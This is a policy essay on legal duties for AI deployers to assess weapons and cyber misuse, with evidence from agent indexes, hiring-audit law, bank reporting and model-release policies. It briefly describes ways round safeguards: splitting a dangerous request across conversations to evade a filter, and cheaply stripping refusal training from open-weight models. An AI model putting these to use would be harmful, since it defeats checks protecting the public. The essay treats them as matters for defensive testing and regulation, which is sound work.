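Firms need a written standard for when to report users to the police, because a report can badly harm an innocent biologist. Failing to report can also be dangerous, as the case against OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting shows. A sensible standard would depend on signs of intent, such as a named target or an attempt to buy materials, and not just on how alarming the science sounds.

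Before the start-up restores a feature that someone has misused, it should fix the weakness and have the red team test the feature again, because the person it banned may already have told others what worked.

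## Whether assessment duties reduce misuse or only produce documents

Testing a product and monitoring its users takes money and scarce experts, so a law that requires this ought to make attacks less likely. Firms may instead file every required document while the risk stays the same. Nobody seems to have measured which happens when deployers have to assess chemical, biological or cyber misuse. The available evidence is indirect, covering what AI companies disclose voluntarily and how older duties have worked in hiring, banking and industry.

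### How a duty could work or fail

A duty to assess misuse can help by making someone responsible. At the laboratory start-up from the earlier examples, an engineer who wants to launch a new tool may assume that the model's maker has thought about biological weapons, while the maker assumes the start-up has. If a named manager has to sign the assessment, she has a personal reason to check whether either of them has.

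The duty can also force the firm to test before launch, when the product is easier to change. After launch, customers may depend on the tool and the firm will be reluctant to withdraw it. The assessment also leaves a record. If something goes wrong, a regulator, insurer or court can compare what the firm knew with what it did, and a manager who expects this may be more careful.

If the law requires only a document, the easiest way to comply is to fill in a template. A template general enough for both a bank and a start-up will contain little that is specific to either. Even a well-meaning firm may have no one who can judge a model's answer about toxins, and a firm whose supplier won't share its test results may have nothing to put in the most important section. If no inspector reads the assessments, careful firms also bear a cost that their careless competitors avoid.

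Serious attacks are so rare that a bad assessment may never come to light. Suppose 1,000 firms sell products like the start-up's, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to a serious attack. The average would be one such attack per decade, or 0.5 if good assessments halved the risk. The chance of a decade with no attack is then about 37% with poor assessments (e^−1) and 61% with good ones (e^−0.5). A regulator could therefore learn very little about the quality of the assessments from ten years without an attack, and would have to examine the assessments themselves.

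### What AI companies disclose

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information about 30 prominent AI agents. Most of the firms behind these agents, other than the leading American AI companies and the Chinese developers, build on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which makes them deployers.

Researchers checked eight kinds of safety information for each of 30 AI agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Information was missing for 66% of entries for agents that automate business tasks and 44% for chat products. Companies had published no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23.

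Only four agents in the index had a system card about the agent itself rather than the underlying model: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that also make the model, so no firm in the index that built on someone else's model had published one.

HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, is a typical case. Its customers build their own agents from templates, using OpenAI's models. HubSpot reports that an outside firm tried to break into its system, but doesn't say how or what the firm found. Staufer and colleagues note that much of the responsibility for safeguards passes to the customer, who can't inspect the model.

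This is evidence about disclosure, and a firm may test its product without publishing anything. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. Some of the gaps may not matter much, since an agent that updates sales records has little need for a virology test. The index also leaves out specialised products, so it would exclude the laboratory assistant and the security firm's hacking agent. It does show that outsiders can't check the safety work of most of these deployers.

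The same firms are better at documenting their compliance with other standards. Of the 30 agents, 25 had a documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2, a common audit of how a company protects its customers' data. Business customers often ask for such certificates before they buy. Deployers can apparently produce evidence when someone with influence over them insists on it, but a data protection certificate doesn't show whether an agent would help an attacker.

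An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found plenty of information about what agents could do and little about safety. The two editions chose their agents differently, so they can't show a precise trend, but there is no sign that safety information was improving on its own.

### Whether companies kept their voluntary promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to have people inside and outside each company test its models for dangers including chemical, biological and cyber misuse. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence that each company had done what it promised.

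The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores probably understate what the companies did. Companies have good reasons to keep their security measures secret, and most of the commitments didn't require them to publish anything. Some commitments also didn't suit the companies that signed them. Wang and colleagues point out that a promise to protect model weights makes little sense for a company that mostly doesn't develop models. A misuse duty copied from a model maker's rulebook would be similarly unsuitable for a bank.

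The larger problem is that the study has no comparison group. The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum and might have tested their models even if they had promised nothing. The scores also don't describe current practice, because they only cover evidence up to the end of 2024.

Neither the agent indexes nor the study of commitments measures the effect of a legal duty. That would require comparing similar deployers with and without a duty to assess misuse. No such comparison seems to exist, which is unsurprising because so few deployers have this duty. Older duties in other fields have existed long enough to produce results.

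### New York City's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have those tools independently audited every year for bias by race and sex. Employers must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tools.

The central measurement in these audits is the "impact ratio". If a tool selects 40% of applicants from one group and 30% from another, the second group's ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. Nobody can calculate the risk that a laboratory assistant will help a poisoner this simply, so if audits work anywhere, one might expect them to work for tools that select applicants.

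*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audit reports (4.6%) and 13 notices to applicants (3.3%). The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used an automated hiring tool, and others may have decided that theirs only advised recruiters and so fell outside the law's definition. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer broke the law or didn't have to publish one.

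The penalties are also small. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports fines of $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. It also reports that most employers that complied buried the information among other disclosures or wrote it in jargon.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department that enforces New York City's AI hiring law. The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a commercial guide for employers, reports that the comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the department had found one.

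The department had particular trouble when an employer didn't disclose its use of AI or post an audit, according to the comptroller's announcement, reprinted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). It therefore relied on employers' own disclosures to detect noncompliance. Enforcement may improve, since the department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

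*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the audit rules don't settle whether an auditor must examine the software alone or the whole hiring process around it. Local Law 144 also doesn't require the employer to act if the auditor finds a large disparity.

By early November 2024, Gerchick et al. (2025) had collected 44 public reports covering 116 audits. Most of these would presumably not be public without the law, but their number doesn't show whether hiring became fairer.

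The same problems with coverage and inspection would easily arise with a duty to assess misuse. Under the EU's AI Act, a firm that fine-tunes a model also decides for itself whether it has crossed the one-third threshold, and it need not tell anyone if it concludes that it hasn't. Testing would be harder for misuse, because auditors can count the thousands of decisions that hiring tools produce but would have no comparable data on misuse. The same design would therefore probably work less well for weapons than it has for hiring in New York.

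### Banks' reports on suspicious customers

Anti-money-laundering law is closer to the deployer's situation because it requires firms to look for misuse by their customers. Almost every country requires banks to report suspicious transactions to the authorities, and a bank that doesn't can face a fine.

The best-known objection is that banks will report too much. Takáts (2011) used a mathematical model to show how excessive fines cause banks to "cry wolf", so that more reports can contain less information. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose filing a report costs a bank $100 and failing to report a criminal transaction costs it $10,000. The bank saves money by reporting any transaction with more than a 1% chance of being criminal. If the fine rises to $1 million, the cut-off falls to 0.01%. The authorities then receive many more reports about innocent people, which makes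 the few important ones harder to find.

*Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* (Jensen, Hansen and Rose, 2025) tests that question with data from 28 EU countries, covering reports from 2006 to 2014 and convictions up to 2016. Reports per person rose by almost 240% on average between 2006 and 2014.

Their simplest model relates the two by a power law:

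convictions = A × reports^0.47

Here A is a constant, and doubling the reports would be associated with about 39% more convictions (2^0.47 ≈ 1.39). But countries differ in many ways that affect both reports and convictions, and both tend to rise over time. When Jensen and colleagues compared each country only with itself and accounted for the general trend, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

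The reports may still be useful. The conviction data had many gaps, with none at all for five countries, and a study with so little data could miss a modest effect. Reports may also deter criminals or help the police recover money without leading to a conviction. FATF's *Italy's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing*, an official evaluation, says that Italian banks' reports help start investigations and trace criminal proceeds. FATF sets the international standards in this field, so it is not neutral about the reports, but the claim is plausible.

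Italy also provides the most useful evidence on inspection. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) covers 736 banks in 2012 and 2013, of which inspectors visited 325. It compares changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at similar uninspected banks. An inspection led to about 18% more suspicious transaction reports.

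The Italian authority rates the seriousness of each report it receives, and serious reports rose about as much as minor ones, so the increase was not just defensive reports of little value. Nearly all of the effect came from inspections that led to some action, from a letter of reprimand to a fine, while inspections without consequences had no clear effect.

After an inspection, banks filed 17% more reports that they marked as high-risk and only 7% more that they marked as low-risk, but the authority's ratings showed no clear shift towards serious cases. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may honestly have believed they were finding riskier transactions, or may have wanted to look more diligent than they were.

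Employees of the two authorities that carried out the inspections also evaluated them, and the inspectors didn't choose banks at random. The statistical matching accounts for only some of the possible differences between inspected and uninspected banks. Still, the finding that firms respond to consequences is plausible and probably applies to AI deployers.

*Dirty Money* (Gao, Pacelli and colleagues, 2022) found that American banks under more pressure to make profits adopt laxer reporting policies, which attract criminal customers. An attacker whom the start-up turns away could likewise go to a competitor that checks customers less carefully. The start-up's record would improve, but the public would be no safer unless the competitor also had to check its customers.

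Two differences limit the comparison with banks. Money laundering is common enough for an authority to learn from experience (Italian banks filed 112,674 reports in those two years), and Italy has trained analysts who can tell a good report from a bad one. Few countries have a body that could grade small firms' assessments of biological misuse. The research on over-reporting is also more relevant to monitoring than to assessment before launch. For example, a hosting company that faced a huge fine for every attacker it missed would have good reason to report thousands of chemistry students to the police.

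### Rules that make firms write their own plans

A law that requires firms to study their own risks is management-based regulation: the firm must plan how it will serve a public goal but can choose its own methods. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, contrast this with rules that prescribe a technology, such as a particular chimney filter, and rules that set a result, such as a limit on emissions.

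"Management-Based Regulation" (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) draws on case studies from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection to argue that requiring firms to assess and manage their own risks can work when firms differ greatly and regulators can't easily measure results. Deployers of general-purpose AI meet both conditions. A bank and a security firm, for example, have almost no risks in common, and nobody can count the attacks that a safeguard prevented.

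Coglianese and Lazer conclude, however, that officials have to intervene at several stages, and that it is often unclear what "good management" means. They don't present the approach as a way to get by with fewer regulators, so a government that required misuse assessments because it had no experts of its own would have misunderstood it.

Case studies can show how a rule succeeded in one place, but not how well it works on average. In 2006, Coglianese and Nash found relatively few empirical studies. The economist Lori Bennear published one of the better ones in 2007. She studied laws that 14 American states adopted in the 1990s, which required factories to plan how to prevent toxic pollution. Using records from about 31,000 factories, she found that those under such laws cut their toxic releases more than the others did. They were also more likely to take steps to produce less waste in the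 first place.

Some of these laws, including the one in Massachusetts, required factories to write a plan but not to carry it out. Writing the plan may therefore do some good by itself, perhaps because it makes engineers look at something they had ignored.

This is the most encouraging of the older evidence, but it doesn't apply well to misuse. A factory that wastes fewer chemicals also buys fewer, so its plan may pay for itself, but the start-up saves nothing when it turns away a suspicious customer. The factory's engineers understand their process, while the start-up only partly understands how its model works. American factories also had to report their toxic releases every year, so neighbours and officials could see whether anything had changed.

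### Signs of a real assessment

A law that only required deployers to write an assessment would probably produce mostly documents, as New York's law did when it produced anything. One backed by inspections and penalties has a better chance of changing what firms do, though none of this evidence shows how much it would reduce the risk of an attack. Whether a particular assessment is worth anything is easier to judge, and the older duties suggest what to look for:

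1. The firm tested the product as deployed, with its tools, instructions and filters. Most deployers in the agent index published nothing of this kind, and New York's rules left it unclear how much of the hiring process an audit had to cover.
2. The assessment changed a decision, such as a launch date, a feature or who could buy the product. An employer in New York can publish an accurate audit that shows serious bias and carry on as before.
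3. The firm stated in advance what result would count as a failure. Otherwise it can call any result acceptable, and "good management" can mean whatever it was already doing.
4. Someone independent checked the evidence. The Italian banks' ratings of their own reports are a reminder that a firm under scrutiny may describe its work more favourably than an outsider would.
5. The firm revised the assessment after incidents. Serious attacks are too rare to learn from, so most of what a firm learns will come from blocked requests, suspicious customers and other firms' mistakes.

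No one seems to have tested whether assessments with these features lead to safer products. The last sign rests more on reasoning than on evidence from the three regimes.

The second sign can also mislead. The bank may correctly conclude from a page of notes that its office assistant adds no important risk, and then change nothing. In that case, a reviewer should ask whether any finding could have changed the bank's plans. A firm could also delay a launch by a week just to have a decision to point to.

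If a regulator turned the list into a form, firms would soon learn to fill it in with standard answers. The list works better as a guide to which records the regulator should ask for.

### Two assessments of the laboratory assistant

The two invented examples below show how the start-up could assess the risk before it adds the camera that watches its users at the bench.

Most of the 46-page formal assessment comes from a template. The responsible person is the head of sales, whose bonus depends on the launch. One chapter summarises the model maker's system card and repeats its conclusion that the model falls below the maker's threshold for serious biological risk. An engineer sent 50 openly dangerous questions to the model through the API, without the camera or the literature search. The model refused 49 of them, which the assessment reports as "98% safe".

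A firm can complete a risk assessment that does little to reduce misuse. For example, it might multiply a likelihood of 1 by a severity of 5 and rate the risk "low", at 5 out of 25, without explaining the likelihood score or stating what total would have stopped the launch. The head of sales might sign the assessment the day before the release and schedule the next review in a year. If the model's developer then replaced the model after two months, nobody at the firm would check whether the assessment still applied.

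The tests described in this document left out the feature under assessment, and no result would have changed the plan. Even so, every factual statement in the document could be true, and it would satisfy a law that required only a written assessment by a named person.

The sound assessment is nine pages long. It starts from the start-up's existing threat profile, the lone person who falsely claims a research affiliation. The start-up chooses a harmless procedure that requires similar skills and sets its filters to block it. The head of research then writes down a failure condition. If either of two hired specialists can get the complete product to guide them through the procedure within three days, the start-up will not supply the camera to unverified customers.

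One specialist succeeds on the second day by spreading the questions over several conversations. The start-up therefore limits the camera to laboratories it has checked and changes its filter to examine all of an account's recent conversations together. In a second three-day test, both specialists fail. At the $150 an hour assumed earlier, their 12 days of work cost $14,400.

A biosecurity consultant who took no part in the tests gets the full logs, picks 20 conversations at random and marks them again. She disagrees with the start-up on two, and the assessment records why. Four months after launch, someone uses a stolen password to log in to a verified laboratory's account. The start-up adds a second login check, writes a new threat profile for stolen accounts and repeats the affected part of the test.

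Even this assessment leaves a lot unknown. Two specialists testing for a few days may miss what a patient attacker would find in several months, and the start-up hasn't measured how much the camera would help a beginner. It can't prove that it prevented an attack, but it found and closed a way round its own safeguards before launch, which is about as much as a firm of this size can show.

An inspector who saw only the two documents might well prefer the 46-page one. To tell which assessment was sound, she would have to ask for the test logs, the date the firm wrote its failure condition, and a record of what changed before launch. The start-up with the sound assessment could send all of these the same afternoon.

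## Whether the duty belongs with the model's maker, the deployer or both

A duty on only the maker or only the deployer will miss something, because the maker usually has the experts and the money to test the model, while the deployer knows what it has added and who its customers are. The most detailed proposal puts most of the duty on makers and a smaller share on the few deployers whose changes could be dangerous. That split works less well for open-weight models, which the maker can't control after release, and for firms that use a model without changing it.

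### Three policies

Williams and colleagues compare three policies towards "downstream developers", meaning firms that fine-tune a model or change how it works from outside, for instance by adding scaffolding. The laboratory start-up, the hosting company and the security firm from the earlier examples are downstream developers, but the bank isn't.

A government could directly regulate firms that modify AI models by requiring them to register, update the maker's documentation, test the modified model, repair weakened safeguards or report incidents. The regulator could then act against a firm that made a dangerous change without relying on the maker. Honest firms would learn what the law requires, and even a simple register would show the government how many of these firms there are.

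The main objection to extending the duty to deployers is that there are too many of them. Suppose a regulator supervised 18,000 firms, the number of organisations that used Microsoft's service for OpenAI models in late 2023, and spent one working day a year on each. It would need about 80 inspectors, and one day is not long enough to check a serious test of biological misuse. Williams and colleagues warn that extending the duty to more firms could lower the quality of assessments, because regulators would have less time for each assessment and there may be too few experts to write them. The costs would also fall hardest on small firms, some of which might leave the market or ignore the law.

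The second policy is to make the maker responsible for limiting what others can do with its model. It could require the maker to test likely modifications before release, vet customers who want to fine-tune the model, cut off those who train it on weapons material, and leave a safety margin. For example, if customers' tools might raise a model's score on a dangerous task from 50 to 60, the maker would need safeguards suited to a model that scores 60.

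Several makers already do some of this, and a regulator could supervise a handful of large companies far more closely than thousands of small ones. But no maker can foresee every modification, and one that fears punishment for its customers' mistakes may forbid harmless ones or store everyone's conversations for longer. The regulator would also have no power over a deployer that got around the maker's controls. Williams and colleagues point out that a company barred from training on certain data might get around the ban by setting up a subsidiary to do the training.

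Under the third policy, the government publishes voluntary guidance or clarifies how negligence law applies, without adding new regulation. Officials can issue guidance quickly and use it to try out a requirement before making it compulsory. Deployers can cite it when they ask a maker for information. Courts can deal with harms that no legislator foresaw. However, firms can ignore guidance, and a lawsuit comes only after someone has been hurt.

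Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance for both model makers and downstream developers. They expect that regulating makers will be necessary, and say the rules should require makers to consider how others might modify their models. Rules for some downstream developers may follow if those firms can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

They want governments to decide when that point has come by investigating whether modified models are causing harm. This makes sense for common harms such as fraud, but biological attacks are too rare for this to work well. Blocked attempts and failed safety tests would give earlier evidence.

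### Picking out the risky modifiers

A law that covers only some deployers needs a way to identify them. Williams and colleagues want criteria that track risk, are easy to measure, are hard to game and don't catch too many firms. Their own list shows how rarely one criterion does all of this:

| Which firms the law would cover | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those above a certain size | Easy to check | Size is a poor guide to risk |
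| Those that use a lot of computation to modify a model | Fairly easy to measure | Misses cheap fine-tuning that removes safeguards |
| Those that fine-tune on data about weapons | Aims at the most worrying changes | Hard to separate from ordinary biology data; misses added tools |
| Those whose modified model performs much better | Closely related to some risks | The firm must modify and test the model first |
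| Those whose model's maker can't monitor changes | Encourages firms to choose monitored models | Falls hardest on open-weight models |

They therefore suggest a combination. The rules would apply only if the original model was already regulated and the firm either knowingly altered its safeguards significantly or had another reason to believe that its change could have made the risk unacceptable. Such a reason might be a warning from the maker, a large improvement on tasks used in high-risk fields, or heavy use of computation.

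A firm that met these conditions would have to register and show either that its change didn't raise the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had dealt with the increase. It could often rely on the maker's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, by showing that the argument still holds for the modified model.

This would work well for the security firm. Its agent is much better at hacking than the model alone, so the firm would probably have to register and show that only its own testers can run the agent, and only against permitted targets. That would take little work for a firm that already has these controls. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, doesn't require the firm to assess misuse.

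The word "knowingly" could discourage the hosting company from testing its model. Suppose fine-tuning on ordinary conversations halves the model's refusal rate. A company that tests before and after would discover this and come under the rules, while one that never tests could say it didn't know. The research on fine-tuning arguably gives every such firm a reason to suspect a problem, but a small company may never have read it. A simple remedy would be to require anyone who fine-tunes a regulated model and offers it to the public to run a short test before and after fine-tuning.

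### Firms that don't change the model

Williams and colleagues leave out firms that use a model without modifying it. That is reasonable for a bank that gives its employees such a model as an office assistant, because the maker has already tested everything the assistant can do for them.

Making the duty depend on whether a firm has modified the model is less reasonable for a service open to anyone. Suppose two hosting companies offer the same open-weight model to anonymous users, and only one has fine-tuned it. Both decide who gets an account, whether to filter requests and whether anyone reads the logs. If the fine-tuning is harmless, the two services carry the same risk, yet only the company that fine-tuned the model would count as a downstream developer.

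It would be better to require a firm to do its own assessment when it changes the model or the model's tools, safeguards or users. A firm that changed none of these could rely on the maker's assessment, keep the maker's safeguards on and report suspected misuse. If the maker had tested a model for use by vetted companies, a firm that offered it to the public would have to assess the risks of doing so, even if it hadn't altered the model.

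The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched to promote open AI, and the Software & Information Industry Association, an American trade group, have argued that guidance on misuse should cover the whole supply chain. This suits companies that publish open weights, since it moves some responsibility to the firms that run the models. It is also sensible, because those firms have controls that the publisher lacks.

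The opposing view is that a firm should be responsible only for what it can change and is competent to judge. A laboratory start-up would then not have to assess a model's knowledge of virology, which it cannot alter or measure well.

These positions are compatible if each firm in the chain gets different tasks. The harder problem is that the power to stop misuse and the expertise to recognize it often belong to different companies. The maker of an open-weight model may employ biologists who understand its dangers, but it can't stop anyone from using the model. The company hosting the model can close an account in seconds, but it may have nobody who can tell a student's question from one asked by someone planning a poisoning. A rule that applied only to firms with both the power and the expertise would therefore exempt both companies.

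### Drugs, aircraft and explosives

Williams and colleagues describe several examples of other industries that have had to divide similar duties between an original manufacturer and downstream firms. Different examples suit different parts of the problem.

A company that makes a generic drug must show that the drug is equivalent to the original, with the same active ingredient, form and strength. European and British regulators require manufacturers to notify them of minor changes to an approved drug and to get approval before making major ones. A deployer that modifies a model could similarly have to show that its version is as safe as the original.

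Equivalence is hard to measure. For most generic drugs taken by mouth, regulators want statistical evidence that the amount reaching the blood is between 80% and 125% of the amount from the original drug. There is no agreed measure like this for how much a model helps with weapons, and a written test is not a substitute.

Aircraft certification is a closer match for firms that add tools. Anyone modifying a certified aircraft, for example by fitting new wingtips, needs a supplemental type certificate. The applicant must show how the new part affects the whole aircraft, and an extensive redesign may need a new certificate. Under a similar rule, the start-up would have to test its camera together with the model, the literature search and the filters.

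But a firm that modifies an aircraft starts from a design that a regulator has already approved. Most AI models have no comparable approval, so a deployer has to rely on the maker's own claims. Any duty to test modifications therefore depends on a duty for the maker to test the original model and share enough of the results.

Both industries also worry mainly about accidents, whereas AI misuse involves attackers who look for whatever the testers missed.

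An EU regulation on the deliberate misuse of chemicals to make explosives requires businesses that sell certain chemicals to check that the buyer has a legitimate purpose, obtain documents such as a licence, and report suspicious transactions. These duties apply to whoever sells the chemical, including a shop that had no part in manufacturing it.

A shopkeeper who sells chemicals doesn't need to know how to make a bomb, because experts have already decided which chemicals require customer checks. Similarly, a government body could use information from model makers to list the AI features that require them, such as software for designing proteins or an agent that exploits security weaknesses. A start-up deploying a model would then have a clear duty that it could carry out without hiring a virologist.

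A list of features would be less precise than a list of chemicals, because the same question about a toxin may come from a doctor or a murderer, and a general-purpose model can answer it without any special tool. The list of features would also go out of date quickly. It would work best for added tools and relaxed safeguards, which a firm knows it is offering, and less well for ordinary conversation.

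Nearly any deployer could also afford a record-keeping duty like the one in food law. European food businesses must be able to identify who supplied a product and which businesses they sold it to. A deployer could similarly record which model and version it uses, what it changed and which firms it supplies. If someone then found a serious weakness in a model, the warning could reach every firm that had built on it.

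### When the maker gives up control

Open-weight models are the hardest case for any rule that relies on the maker. The maker's most important decision about such a model is whether to publish the weights.

*Beyond the binary*, a proposal from the European think tank CFG, calls for a tiered approach to releasing models, based on demonstrated safety and the context of the release. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes its main models under the permissive MIT licence, adopted such a policy in December 2026.

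As TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes it, the policy compares each new model with existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The result decides what must happen before DeepSeek publishes the weights:

- **Weaker than the strongest open-weight model:** DeepSeek can publish the weights.
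- **Equal to or better than that model:** DeepSeek must first do further analysis, reduce the risks and get internal approval.
- **At or above the level of the leading models worldwide:** DeepSeek keeps the weights private unless it can document a sufficient safety margin below its "red lines", the limits it has set on risk.

DeepSeek makes the comparison separately in each area, so a model with mediocre overall scores could still need extra checks if it is unusually good at hacking. Approval to offer a model through DeepSeek's own website or API doesn't count as approval to publish it. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that DeepSeek had not announced that it would withhold any particular model.

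For models intended for download, DeepSeek will also run tests without the filters it uses on its own service, because those filters don't come with the weights. This is clearly better than testing only the filtered chatbot. But the downloaded model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, and a downstream modifier can cheaply remove that training. To learn what an attacker could get from the model, a maker has to test it without the refusals too.

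A weakness of the comparison with other models is that a model can stop needing extra analysis and approval while remaining just as useful to a criminal. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test, the best closed model scores 80, and DeepSeek has a new model that scores 70. DeepSeek's model needs extra analysis and approval. If a competitor then releases an open-weight model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model no longer needs them, because it is weaker than the strongest open-weight model.

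DeepSeek could correctly reply that the marginal risk has fallen, because the criminal can now download the competitor's model. But if every company judged its duty by marginal risk, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest.

The policy also relies on DeepSeek to judge its own products. An ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the riskier releases. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the committee's members come from DeepSeek's management, legal, product and other teams, with outside experts joining when necessary. 刘 questions whether AI companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with their commercial interests.

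The policy would help a hosting company somewhat. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), future model cards will state which risks DeepSeek evaluated and why it published the model. But DeepSeek uses expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. It also hasn't committed to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for the most capable models, so the hosting company would know DeepSeek's conclusion but couldn't check it.

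### Distributors, hosts and the police

If a maker publishes a dangerous model anyway, other organisations have to limit the damage. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, examines how particular mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out how it happened. The study also makes nine falsifiable predictions about the first such attack.

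This approach is useful for allocating duties because an attack may depend on more than one failure. A maker might publish a model after weak tests, a host might let anyone use it, and a government might miss a warning. If the law held only one party responsible, each could excuse itself by truthfully saying that the attack would not have happened without the others' mistakes.

Companies that host models could reasonably bear part of the duty. There are probably far fewer of them than firms building products on models. A host that runs a public chat service can also check customers, filter requests, keep logs and close accounts, even if someone has modified the model. Williams and colleagues leave the regulation of hosts to further research, but mention that governments could encourage hosts to adopt guidance.

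Each company's duty would have to suit what it can see. A download site can remove a file and require proper documentation, but it can't see what people do with the model afterwards. A company that rents out computers may not know that a customer is running an AI model, and most customers would object if it looked, so it might only have to identify customers who use very large amounts of computing power. A chat service sees every request, so it would be reasonable to make it monitor for misuse.

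The case for a duty on hosts is strongest for the largest open-weight models, because few attackers can run them on their own hardware. But a strict national rule could drive customers, including those it was meant to catch, to hosts in other countries.

In the remaining cases, no company can see the misuse. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), published by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, argues that the United Kingdom should clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before criminals use them routinely. It calls on policymakers, police and researchers to prepare the necessary guidance, working relationships and skills now.

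RUSI notes that most documented criminal use so far has involved closed models. This may be partly because Anthropic and OpenAI can see how people use their models and publish what they find, while nobody receives the logs of a model running on a criminal's own computer. The low number of known cases involving open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that they are safer.

### What each allocation leaves uncovered

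| Who has the duty | What nobody would have to deal with |
|---|---|
| Makers only | Tools the maker didn't foresee, such as the start-up's camera; refusals that someone removes from an open-weight model |
| Firms that modify a model | An unmodified model that a host offers to anonymous users |
| Every deployer | Dangers in the original model that deployers lack the expertise to find |
| Hosts only | A small model on an attacker's own computer; tools that a host's customers add |
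| Nobody, with guidance and negligence law instead | A careless firm that has not yet hurt anyone, or one too poor to pay for the harm |

Splitting the tasks would close most of these gaps. The maker would test the model, including the changes it can foresee, and tell customers which conditions its tests covered. A deployer would assess only what it had added, the safeguards it had weakened and the people it had given access. The bank would still need only a page of notes, but the start-up would have to examine its camera. Hosts would check customers and watch for misuse. Governments would say which features need extra care, since they know the most about attackers.

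If firms share the duty, each may assume that another has done the work. The law would have to specify who does each task and require the maker to give deployers the information they need, which ordinary customers can't count on getting today.

Even this arrangement would not cover someone who downloads an open-weight model, removes its refusals and runs it at home. That person is not a deployer in any practical sense and will not write an assessment. Apart from the police and existing controls on dangerous materials, the only safeguard is the maker's decision before release whether to publish the weights.
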